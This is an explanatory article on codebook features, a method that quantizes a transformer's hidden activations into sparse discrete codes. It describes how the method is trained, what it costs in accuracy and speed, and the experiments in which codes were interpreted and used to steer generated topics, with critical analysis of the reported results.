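# Codebook features: sparse, discrete hidden states for interpretable and steerable neural networks

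## What codebook features are and how a codebook layer works

Codebook features are a method for altering a neural network so that people can read parts of its internal state as short lists of items. An ordinary language model computes long lists of continuous numbers, and the meaning of any one number is usually obscure. The method adds layers that replace such a list with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned collection called a codebook. Each code is either on or off. To find out what a code stands for, a person can look up the passages where it comes on, guess its meaning, and test the guess by switching the code on by hand and seeing what the model writes.

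Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman introduced the method in October 2023, in the paper *Codebook Features*. Tamkin led the research while at Stanford University, where Goodman supervised his doctorate. Taufeeque, of the research organisation FAR AI, led the engineering. FAR AI's profile *Alex Tamkin* now lists Tamkin as a research scientist at Anthropic. The final version, *Codebook Features* (2024), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

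The idea of codebook features comes from ordinary software. A program keeps separate pieces of information in separate variables, and a variable for a yes-or-no fact is either true or false. A neural network mixes many pieces of information in one vector, and because the numbers are continuous, no piece is ever fully off. Codebooks make the network's hidden state more like a program's, with some loss of accuracy.

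### Why single neurons are hard to read

The method applies to many kinds of network but was tested on transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP block then processes each token separately. Each attention head and MLP block computes an activation vector for each token, which is the list of numbers it passes on.

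The parts communicate through a running sum, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After two layers, the stream is the sum of five vectors: the starting vector, two attention outputs and two MLP outputs. Each part takes its input from the stream and changes it only by adding its output.

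Large language models are hard to interpret partly because a neuron, meaning one position in an activation vector, seems rarely to stand for a single feature of the input, such as "this is a month". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, if it tolerates some overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur together.

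Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. This overlap, called superposition, makes single neurons respond to unrelated things.

Researchers do not yet know how far superposition explains large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists it among the field's core hypotheses, none of which has been rigorously proved. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that neurons can also have several meanings when there are no more features than dimensions. If two features lie at right angles to each other but are not aligned with the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features.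 Codebooks do not depend much on which account is right. A code can point in any direction, and a codebook can hold far more codes than the vector has dimensions, so it has room for one code per feature in both cases. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces one code per feature.

### Vector quantization

A codebook layer uses vector quantization, a technique older than neural language models. It replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so anyone who has the list needs only the entry's number. Engineers developed vector quantization for data compression. *Codebook features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman's introductory web page, names the VQ-VAE as the technique's most prominent use in machine learning.

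Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, designed the VQ-VAE to compress images, sound and video. For images, one network turns a 128 by 128 pixel picture into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors. The system replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned entries, measured by straight-line distance, and a second network rebuilds the picture from these entries. Each choice of entry takes 9 bits, so the grid takes 9,216 bits, compared with 393,216 for the raw picture, a reduction of about 43 times. The rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

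Tamkin and colleagues made three changes. They quantize at every layer of an existing network, instead of once between the two halves of an autoencoder. They choose codes by angle rather than distance. They also activate several codes from the same codebook at once and add them up, so a codebook of modest size can produce an enormous number of outputs.

### The forward pass

Let *a* be the activation vector that enters a codebook with C codes, and let k be the number of codes that can be active at once. The layer does three things.

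1. It computes the cosine similarity between *a* and every code *c*: the dot product *a* · *c* divided by the product of the two lengths, |*a*| |*c*|. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.
2. It picks the k codes with the highest similarity.
3. It outputs the plain sum of those k codes and discards *a*.

In a two-dimensional example of the rule, *a* = (3, 4) has length 5, the codebook has four codes, and k = 2.

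| Code | Dot product with (3, 4) | Length of code | Cosine similarity | On? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | no |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 1.41 | 0.99 | yes |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | 1 | −0.6 | no |

The output is (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3). Doubling the input to (6, 8) changes no similarity, so the output is still (1, 3). The layer discards the length of *a*, so the next part of the network receives the same output whether the signal is strong or weak. The similarities, 0.99 and 0.8, determine which codes are active but do not weight the sum. A sparse autoencoder, the better-known tool for finding features, by contrast keeps a strength for each feature.

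The layer also discards small differences in angle unless they change which codes it activates. Every input that points between 45 and 112.5 degrees from the horizontal gives (1, 3). An input just below 45 degrees, such as (4, 3), activates (2, 0) instead of (0, 2), which changes the output to (3, 1).

The rule also scores each code separately instead of looking for the best combination. In the example, (1, 1) alone points almost exactly along *a*, and adding the runner-up to get (1, 3) lowers the cosine similarity with *a* to 0.95. A code's length doesn't affect whether it is chosen, but it does affect the output, so (0, 2) changes the sum more than (1, 1) does. Training has to find codes whose sums are useful under this rule.

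The real layer also applies layer norm, a standard rescaling of a vector's numbers to a common mean and spread, before the comparison. Tamkin and colleagues included this step because it improved accuracy and stability. The example leaves it out because, with only two dimensions, layer norm would reduce nearly every input to (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

### Where the codebooks sit

Each attention head has its own codebook. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently. Each head computes a small result vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, multiplies it by its own output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. The codebook is applied to the result vector just before that multiplication. Because the output matrix is fixed after training, each attention code adds the same vector to the residual stream whenever it is active.

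For an MLP block, the codebook acts on the block's final output, just before the addition to the residual stream. This output is as wide as the stream. Tamkin and colleagues also tried a grouped version, which splits the output into 16 equal pieces and gives each piece its own codebook.

The paper's largest model is a 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia family. It has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and a stream 1,024 numbers wide, so each head's result vector has 64 numbers. With one codebook per head, the model has 384 codebooks. At the default size of 10,000 codes each, they contain 3.84 million codes and about 246 million numbers, which is more than half the original model's parameter count.

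Codebooks on the heads and MLP blocks leave the residual stream itself unquantized. This is deliberate, because an unbroken running sum is important for training deep networks. The accompanying software package, *Codebook Features* on PyPI, can also put a codebook on the output of a whole transformer layer, but the models in the paper use heads and MLP blocks. If both the heads and the MLP blocks have codebooks, every term that the layers add to the stream comes from a list of codes, so one could in principle write down the model's whole state for a token as those lists plus the starting vector. If only the heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks still add continuous vectors that no code describes.

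The authors put codebooks on both attention and MLP blocks only in small models. For the 410-million-parameter model, they trained separate attention and MLP variants. The one they analysed has codebooks only on attention, with k = 8, so its codes represent the output of the attention heads but not what the MLP blocks add.

### How much information gets through

A codebook is a bottleneck because its output depends only on which k of its C codes are on. The codes are summed, so their order does not matter, and the number of possible outputs is at most "C choose k", the number of ways to pick k items from C. The capacity in bits is log₂ of that number, rounded up. With C = 10,000 and k = 1, there are 10,000 choices, which takes 14 bits because 10,000 is between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384). With k = 8, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ choices, which takes 91 bits. Tamkin and colleagues compare these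 figures with the storage size of a vector of 1,024 numbers.

| What passes | Bits | Reduction from 16-bit vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 | none |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 | 4-fold |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 | 20-fold |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 | 180-fold |
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 | 1,170-fold |

FAR AI's announcement of *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reported a more than 100-fold reduction in bits, usually with a loss of less than 5% in next-token accuracy. The 180-fold figure in the table is consistent with that, but it describes a single codebook with k = 8 for a full vector of 1,024 numbers. The 410-million-parameter attention model has 16 codebooks per layer, which together can pass 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits. The full vector has 16,384 bits, so the reduction is about 11-fold. The ratio is the same for a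 single head, where 64 numbers at 16 bits each make 1,024 bits and the codebook passes 91. A factor of 100 would therefore be about nine times too large for this model.

An MLP codebook with k = 100 gives the 20-fold reduction in the table, but the paper also reports versions with k = 64 that compress much less. These have codebooks either on every head or on the 16 pieces of each MLP output. With 10,000 codes, each codebook can pass 555 bits, so a set of 16 can pass nearly 8,900. That is more than half the original amount and more than twice what a 4-bit vector would carry, although the paper describes codebooks in general as much tighter than 4-bit quantization.

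The claim holds only for the MLP codebooks in a small four-layer model trained on artificial number sequences. The stream in that model is 128 numbers wide and k is 1, so each MLP codebook cuts 2,048 bits to 14, a factor of 146. The reduction at each of the four heads is only about 37-fold.

These figures all compare upper limits. A vector stored in 16,384 bits need not carry that much information, and a codebook seldom uses its full capacity. In the two-dimensional example, only four of the six pairs of codes can occur. No input can select (2, 0) together with (0, 2), for instance, because (−1, 0) scores higher than both if the input points down and to the left, and (1, 1) scores higher than at least one of them if it points anywhere else. Trained codebooks also leave many codes unused. In the small model's first MLP block, only 11 of the 10,000 codes were activated in the paper's test data,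 so the codebook passed on less than 4 bits.

The residual stream makes a larger difference than any of these corrections. In a VQ-VAE, the second network receives only the chosen entries, so the 43-fold figure applies to its entire input. In the 410-million-parameter attention model, each layer adds 1,456 bits of codes to the residual stream, but the MLP block in the same layer also adds an unquantized vector of 16,384 bits. The codebooks in that model therefore limit only what attention can pass on at each step.

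## How the network is trained and how much performance it loses

Inserting new codebooks into a working network would ruin its performance, because their codes start out unrelated to the vectors they replace. Tamkin and colleagues therefore finetune the network, which means training an already trained model further. This takes less compute than training from scratch.

1. The model processes a batch of text, and every codebook replaces its input with the sum of k codes.
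2. The training program computes two losses, which are measures of error, and adds them.
3. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient of the total, meaning the rate at which the total changes with each weight and each code.
4. It moves the weights and the active codes a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

### The two losses

The first loss is the one used to train the model originally. For each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The second is the mean squared error between a codebook's output and its input, the average of the squared differences between their numbers. The total is

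L = L_LM + λ L_MSE,

where L_LM is the next-token loss, L_MSE is the mean squared error and the weight λ is 1.

The loss includes the second term because the network chooses codes by cosine similarity, which ignores length. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the input (3, 4) activates the codes (0, 2) and (1, 1), which add up to (1, 3). The differences from the input are 2 and 1, so the mean squared error is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Stretching (1, 1) to (100, 100) would not change which codes activate, but the output would become (100, 102) and the error would rise to about 9,500. Tamkin and colleagues found that without this penalty, codes often grew during training and made it unstable.

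Training can reduce the error term by moving the codes towards the input, or by changing the earlier layers so that the input moves towards the codes. The second way would let half-trained codes distort a network that already works. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the input as a constant when gradients are computed for the error term, so that this term updates only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found the stop-gradient important for preserving the network's abilities.

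The VQ-VAE, the image compressor from which the method descends, moves codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs and also moves the outputs towards their chosen entries. Van den Oord and colleagues achieved the second movement by adding a third loss term, the commitment loss. They gave it a weight of 0.25 and found that any weight from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well. Codebook features have no such term, so only next-token prediction trains the rest of the network to suit the codes.

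### Training through a discrete choice

Gradients normally pass through a network because a small change in one number causes a small change in the next. A codebook prevents this. If the input (3, 4) changes slightly, the same two codes stay on and the output remains exactly (1, 3), so the true gradient for the input is zero. Where one code replaces another, the output jumps and has no gradient. The layers before the codebook would therefore learn nothing through it.

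The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the gradient at the layer's output as the gradient at its input, as if the layer had left its input unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) described this method for on-or-off neurons.

Suppose the gradient at the output (1, 3) is (−0.5, 0.2), which means the loss would fall if the first number rose and the second fell. The estimator passes (−0.5, 0.2) back to the input, and training adjusts the earlier weights to increase the input's first number and decrease its second. After enough steps, the input may reach (4, 3), where the code (2, 0) replaces (0, 2) and the output becomes (3, 1). The output's first number has then risen and its second has fallen, as intended, although no single small step could have shown that this would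 happen.

The gradients for the codes need no approximation because the output is the sum of the active codes. Each active code gets the gradient (−0.5, 0.2), and each inactive code gets none. A code can therefore also move to wherever it helps prediction, unlike an entry in a VQ-VAE, which learns only by moving towards the encoder's outputs.

The copied gradient becomes less accurate as the codebook's output moves away from its input. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) identifies a mismatch between the network's vectors and the code vectors as the main cause of instability in this kind of training. The mean squared error term therefore probably also helps by keeping these vectors close enough for the estimator to work. Tamkin and colleagues trained networks of up to 24 layers with a codebook in each layer.

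The training runs were small. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained for 20,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each step used 24 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 490 million tokens. A one-layer, 21-million-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps, or about 4.9 billion tokens, on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories.

### Which parts of the training matter

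Tamkin and colleagues tested the recipe with ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time. All the models in the table have codebooks on attention only. The two language models are scored on next-token accuracy. The state-machine model continues an artificial sequence in which 10 of 100 possible next states are valid. Its score is the share of its transitions that are valid, so random guessing would give 10%.

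| Training | WikiText-103, 24 layers | TinyStories, 1 layer | State machine, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained start, everything trained | 46.16% | 57.91% | 96.39% |
| Random start, everything trained | 38.53% | 55.67% | 52.35% |
| Network frozen, codebooks trained on the original loss | 31.22% | 47.08% | 58.48% |
| Network frozen, codebooks trained on reconstruction only | 28.35% | 51.73% | 43.44% |

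Training the codes on the original loss with the network frozen lowers performance by 15 points on WikiText-103, 11 on TinyStories and 38 on the state machine. Evidently the network's weights must also adapt to the bottleneck, so the codes describe the finetuned network and may not describe the original one.

When trained from random weights, the codebook model loses nearly 8 points on WikiText-103, but 490 million tokens is very little training for a model of this size without pretraining. On TinyStories, with a far smaller model and ten times as many tokens, the gap is only about 2 points. The WikiText-103 result shows that pretraining helps when training tokens are limited, but it doesn't rule out training codebook models from scratch.

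The order of the last two rows is also unreliable. On TinyStories, codes trained only to copy their inputs did better than codes trained on the original loss, the reverse of the result on the other two tasks. The authors did not tune the settings thoroughly for each ablation.

### The cost in accuracy

The main results on WikiText-103 compare four codebook versions of the 410-million-parameter model with two ordinary models, all finetuned on the same data. The third column gives the number of codes that are on for each token in each layer, which is k times the number of codebooks in that layer.

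| Model | k per codebook | Codes on per layer | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | – | – | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | – | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention | 8 | 128 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, attention | 64 | 1,024 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLP | 100 | 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 410M, MLP in 16 groups | 64 | 1,024 | 2.57 | 48.46% |

The attention model with k = 8 scored 46.68% here, half a point higher than in the ablations, and the paper does not explain the difference. A gap of that size between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

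In the ICML version, Tamkin and colleagues call the loss "only modest degradation in performance". That is fair for the k = 64 model, whose accuracy drops by 2.1 percentage points, but not for the MLP model with k = 100, which drops by 8 points. The k = 8 model drops by 3.8 points, or 7.6% of the original accuracy, which leaves it only as accurate as the ordinary 160-million-parameter model. The codebooks have therefore cancelled the benefit of making the model two and a half times larger.

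In the FAR AI announcement, Tamkin and colleagues say the performance loss is usually below 5%, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original model's accuracy. Three of the four models stay within 5 percentage points of the original, but only two stay within 5% of its accuracy. Those two have 1,024 active codes per layer, as many as the residual stream has dimensions. They keep more accuracy because their bottleneck is much looser, but a person reading their state would have to look up eight times as many codes as in the k = 8 model.

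The MLP codebooks did badly at first, and raising k brought smaller and smaller gains. Splitting each block's output into 16 groups, a scheme called product quantization, raised accuracy by 6 points, but grouping may account for only part of that gain. The grouped model also used a learning rate ten times higher for its codes, and the authors found that this change alone improved its accuracy by 4% to 5%. The other codebook models used the default rate, so some of them might also improve with a higher one.

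The performance loss is smaller on TinyStories. The pretrained model scored 56.22%, and finetuning it without codebooks raised this to 59.27%. The finetuned score is the fairer baseline because the codebook models had the same extra training. Attention codebooks with k = 8 scored 57.91%, a drop of 1.4 points, while MLP codebooks with k = 100 scored 59.47%, slightly above the baseline. The loss may be smaller because simple stories are easier to predict than Wikipedia, or because a one-layer model has only one layer of bottlenecks for errors to pass through. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

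"Codebook Features" does not measure how much performance is lost when attention and MLP codebooks are combined in the 410-million-parameter model. It evaluates the language models by next-token prediction and samples of their writing, so it also doesn't measure any loss of knowledge or reasoning. The samples were largely grammatical, but their facts were unreliable with or without codebooks.

### Dead codes and rare codes

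Tamkin and colleagues counted dead codes, which never activate after training, in a state-machine model with k = 1 and codebooks on both attention and MLP blocks. The model has 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes each. On about 1.3 million test tokens, only 13,855 of the 200,000 codes were ever active, or about 7%. The codebook with the most active codes, on an attention head in the third layer, used only 3,071. This is partly because the task is simple. Its text contains only ten different digits, and the codes in the first MLP block mostly identify the current digit, so that block needs only its 11 active codes.

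Training itself can also cause codes to stop being used. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in VQ-VAE image models. Each update changes the network, so the vectors it produces drift. The selected codes move with them, but the others stay in place, and eventually no input is close enough to select them. With codebook features, the network also changes during training, and updates also reach only the active codes.

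Lu and colleagues used two methods, each of which brought nearly all codes into use. One also updates the unselected codes, moving them less the farther they are from the current input. The other passes the whole codebook through a small trainable network, so that each update shifts every code. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) still lists unused codes as a longstanding difficulty, especially in large codebooks.

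Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, had the same problem in a language model with a built-in bottleneck, where up to 90% of features died in early experiments. They fixed this by rescaling each feature's score using its own running average and spread before selecting the highest-scoring features, so that a feature with generally low scores could still be selected.

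Dead codes waste memory, but Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with fewer codes led to lower accuracy. Perhaps a larger initial set makes it more likely that some code lies near each direction the network needs.

The codes that do activate are used very unequally. In the TinyStories model, a few are active extremely often and most hardly ever, as with words in ordinary language. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) treats such imbalance as a form of collapse, even if every code is in use. That makes sense for compression, where a rarely used code wastes capacity. For interpretation, the imbalance may be harmless or even desirable. Dragons appear in stories less often than full stops, so a codebook with one code for each should use the dragon code less. But rare codes get few training updates and give people few examples from which to guess their meaning.

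### Generation speed

Codebooks also slow the model down, because each one compares its input with all 10,000 codes for every token. FAISS, a library for fast nearest-vector search, recovers part of the lost speed. Tamkin and colleagues measured the speed with and without FAISS on an A100 graphics processor.

| Model | Tokens per second | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| 70M, no codebooks | 57.5 | – |
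| 70M, codebooks with FAISS | 37.4 | −35% |
| 70M, codebooks without FAISS | 27.9 | −51% |
| 410M, no codebooks | 14.8 | – |
| 410M, codebooks with FAISS | 7.2 | −51% |
| 410M, codebooks without FAISS | 4.6 | −69% |

The comparisons account for only part of the slowdown. In the 410-million-parameter model, they add about 246 million multiplications per token to the roughly 400 million the model already needs. That would lengthen the running time by around 60%, but without FAISS the running time more than triples. Much of the delay therefore probably comes from the software, and the authors expect custom code and approximate search to reduce it. For now, the k = 8 model is as accurate as a 160-million-parameter model but runs at most half as fast as a 410-million-parameter one. Bottlenecks that score every feature at each layer also slow training, by a factor of 3 to 16 in tests by Mack and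 colleagues.

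## Reading the codes and steering with them: the experiments

Codebooks make a network slower and less accurate, so they are useful only if people can read the codes and use them to steer the network. To test this, Tamkin and colleagues guessed a code's role from the passages where it was active, then switched it on and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For example, a code that is active around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" may relate to fire. The second step is needed because a code could be active in every passage about fire and still have no effect on what the network writes.

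The first step is easier with codes than with neurons, whose weak activity may also carry information. A code is either on or off, so a list of the tokens that activate it covers all its activity.

### A task with known states

Nobody has a full list of the features that a network should represent in ordinary text, so Tamkin's team started with an artificial task, TokFSM, whose features they knew in advance. It uses a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a set number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. This one has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each has ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely.

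The network reads the sequence one digit at a time, so the states 18, 00, 39 become 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To continue a sequence, it has to join digits into states, work out which states can come next, and write one of them digit by digit. The network is small, with four layers and activation vectors of 128 numbers.

Two families of codes appeared in the last three MLP blocks. Each state code activates at the second digit of one particular state, such as the 0 in 40, when the network has to predict the first digit of the next state. That prediction depends only on the current state. State-plus-digit codes activate one digit later, such as at the 5 in 40-59, when the prediction depends on both the previous state and the new digit.

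This machine has 100 states and 686 possible combinations of a state and a following digit. A block with 128 outputs could give each state its own neuron, but not each combination. The state-plus-digit codes are therefore better evidence than the state codes that codebooks can separate features in superposition.

Other codes were less tidy. One activated whenever the digits 4, 8 and 9 appeared in a row, whether they belonged to 04-89 or to 48-90. Some codes in the attention heads grouped states that share a first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, which have nothing else in common. Some codes had no pattern that the authors could find.

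"Codebook Features" compares codes with neurons by treating each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it catches. A neuron needs a threshold to count as on or off, so the paper sets each neuron's threshold to match the code's recall, then picks the most precise neuron. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%.

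That is a large gap, but a single neuron is a weak baseline. If features are in superposition, no single neuron should detect them well. A classifier trained on all 128 numbers would have been a harder test.

The network in these tests was also poor at its task. It was the version with k = 1 and codebooks on both attention and MLP blocks, which is the easiest to read because each codebook has exactly one active code.

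| Codebooks | k | Codes per codebook | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP (analysed) | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

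In this task, the analysed model had the cleanest codes but had lost the most ability, and more than a third of its transitions were invalid. This is hard to see from next-digit accuracy, because the successors are random and even a perfect model would get only about 47% of the digits right. Raising k to 128 nearly restores the original performance, but then each codebook has as many active codes as an MLP output has numbers.

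### Swapping one state for another

Because the right answers are known, TokFSM can be used to test whether the codes cause the network's predictions. Suppose the sequence has just reached state 40. The experimenter replaces the active code for 40 with the code for another state, say 59, and runs the rest of the network. If the codes work as labeled, the network should now predict the successors of 59.

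Tamkin and colleagues measured the result with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where M is the average of P and Q and each sum runs over the possible next tokens. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical. The authors divided it by its value before the swap, so 1 means no movement towards the new state and 0 means a complete match.

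Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state. The predictions matched the new state even more closely with state-plus-digit codes. Swapping the code in a single MLP block, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. Swapping the code in one block is probably not enough because the other blocks still add the code for the old state to the residual stream.

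This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper. It shows that the codes control the network's predictions, although many of those predictions are wrong.

The match between codes and states also weakens in the later layers, where several states often share a code. The network's predictions were much more alike for two states that shared a code than for a random pair. The authors suggest that the later layers move from identifying the current state to predicting the next digit, so states that lead to similar predictions no longer need separate codes.

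The number of codes in use fits this account. On the test data, the second and third MLP blocks used 1,027 and 943 codes, enough for one per state and one per combination. The fourth used only 247, so many of these had to share a code. Sharing may also explain some of the invalid transitions, since two states with similar predictions rarely have exactly the same successors.

### Codes in language models

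For ordinary text, the authors examined two models with codebooks on attention only and k = 8: the one-layer model trained on children's stories and the 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Among the Wikipedia model's codes they found ones for:

- months after a preposition, as in "in August"
- years in the 2000s
- names starting with B
- units of area, such as square miles
- words of evaluation, such as "well" and "excellent".

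The story model had codes for fighting, fire, negative emotions and the word "you" in dialogue.

Many codes activate near the relevant word instead of on it. The fighting code, for example, can activate on "the" but not on a neighbouring "quarrel". The authors suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. This is plausible because the codebooks are applied to the outputs of attention heads, which combine information from the current token and earlier ones. Anyone who looks only at the token where a code activates, and not at the surrounding passage, could easily mislabel the code.

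They then repeated the comparison with neurons on the Wikipedia model. They picked codes with simple patterns and wrote a regular expression, a text-search rule, for each. The rule for years beginning with 2, for example, matches a 2 followed by three more digits. They treated each rule's matches as the correct answers and compared each code with the best neuron at equal recall. On average, the codes' precision was more than 30% higher.

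The selection favours the codes because the authors wrote rules for codes they had already judged interpretable, and nobody did the same for interpretable neurons. They acknowledge a possible slight bias but argue that searching "all 410 million neurons" reduces it. That number appears to be the model's parameter count. The model would have about 98,000 MLP neurons across its 24 layers, assuming 4,096 hidden neurons per block, the usual size for a model of this width. The authors could choose from 3.84 million codes. Although many of those may never activate, the codes had far more chances to include a good detector.

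The result also covers only the readable codes. In the one-layer model, the authors found that most codes had an understandable meaning. In the larger model, "many codes appear uninterpretable at a glance", according to the Stanford AI Lab page about the work. The authors suggest that larger codebooks might help, or that some codes have a clear meaning only in combination with others. They did not measure what share of the larger model's codes people can interpret.

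### Steering the topic

Tamkin and colleagues searched for topic codes by looking for codes that were on for more than half the tokens in a passage, since a topic usually lasts longer than a word or a phrase. They checked these by hand and kept the ones that also came on in other passages about the same topic. They then forced the chosen codes on at every token of a prompt and of the text the model generated.

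With k = 8, there are two ways to do this. Let c₁ to c₈ be the active codes in one attention head, ordered from most to least similar to the input, and let t be the topic code.

| Intervention | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| None | c₁ + c₂ + … + c₈ |
| Replace one code | c₁ + c₂ + … + c₇ + t |
| Replace all codes | 8t |

Replacing one of the head's eight codes with the topic code keeps most of the head's normal output, while replacing all eight removes everything else from that output and adds the topic code eight times. The network never repeats a code on its own, because it always picks eight different ones. Repeating a code makes its strength adjustable, which it isn't in normal use.

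For the Wikipedia model, the authors counted how many generated texts mentioned the topic.

| Topic | Topic codes found | Heads that contain them | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Song | 17 | 11 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |
| Film | 12 | 5 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Video game | 18 | 4 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

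When the authors replaced all the codes in a head, they filled it with copies of a single topic code, even if the head had several. The number of codes used this way therefore equals the number of heads overwritten. Football's 18 codes lie in 8 of the model's 384 heads, so overwriting about 2% of the heads was enough to put football in nearly every text.

"One code replaced" is also a loose description, because if a head had several topic codes, the intervention inserted all of them. The 18 video-game codes lie in only four heads, so on average they replaced more than half of the eight active codes in each.

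The authors tested only the milder intervention on the story model. The share of stories mentioning dragons rose from 2.5% to 65%, fire from 2.5% to 100%, and friends from 42.5% to 75%. The FAR AI announcement by Tamkin and colleagues says that the dragon code makes the network write about dragons "most of the time", which is consistent with the 65% result.

Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests that the authors generated 40 texts per condition. If so, the milder intervention raised film mentions from 11 texts to 17 and song mentions from 8 to 13. Chance could explain changes that small, but not football's rise from 3 texts to 19 and then 38.

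The scoring was crude. A text counted as being about a topic if it contained a word from a short list for that topic. The only word on the video game list was "game", so an article about a football game would count as being about video games. The football list included "player", "league" and "trophy", which appear in articles about many sports.

Word matching also doesn't measure the quality of the text. Some of the examples read well. When the model was steered towards video games and given the opening "The war was fought", it called the war "only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles". The topic often appeared many words into the text, at a point where it fitted. But the authors describe the steered children's stories as often incoherent. One story, steered towards slides, begins with a big cake that wants to escape and explore the world.

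In the abstract of the ICML version, Tamkin and colleagues add that activating codes can also steer pronoun gender, but they give no figures there. Pronouns could be a more precise test than topics, because a successful change from "he" to "she" should leave the rest of the text nearly the same. Such precision is hard to achieve. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* warns that steering can harm the quality and relevance of a response. In one of its gender steering examples, the model explained that women have historically dominated nursing, and in another it wrote about elementary school teachers.

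### What a fair comparison would involve

Tamkin and colleagues did not compare codes with other ways of steering, such as a prompt that asks for the topic or just mentions it, or a steering vector, which is a direction that the user adds to the activation vectors. They argue that codes are more convenient than steering vectors because the user can see where a concept is active and does not need to try many layers and strengths. That is a reasonable argument about effort, but it doesn't show that codes steer better.

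In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind for other methods. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model at two layers each, with 500 concepts per task. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

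The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero too, so a method that puts football into every answer but ruins the grammar gets a zero. Wu and colleagues chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, so that no method could benefit from a setting that happened to suit the test.

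Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, then measures how far a new vector points in that direction. This method would be a much better baseline for the codes than single neurons were.

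AxBench did not include codebook models, so it is unclear where they would rank. Some of its tasks would also need to change for the 410-million-parameter model, which was not trained to follow instructions. But a prompt that mentions football would be an easy baseline to add, and it would probably score well on word matching.

Average scores can also hide failures. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors work on average but the size of their effect varies. The topic experiments give one percentage per topic, mostly from a few fixed openings, so they cannot show how much a code's effect depends on the prompt.

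### Codes in a game-playing agent

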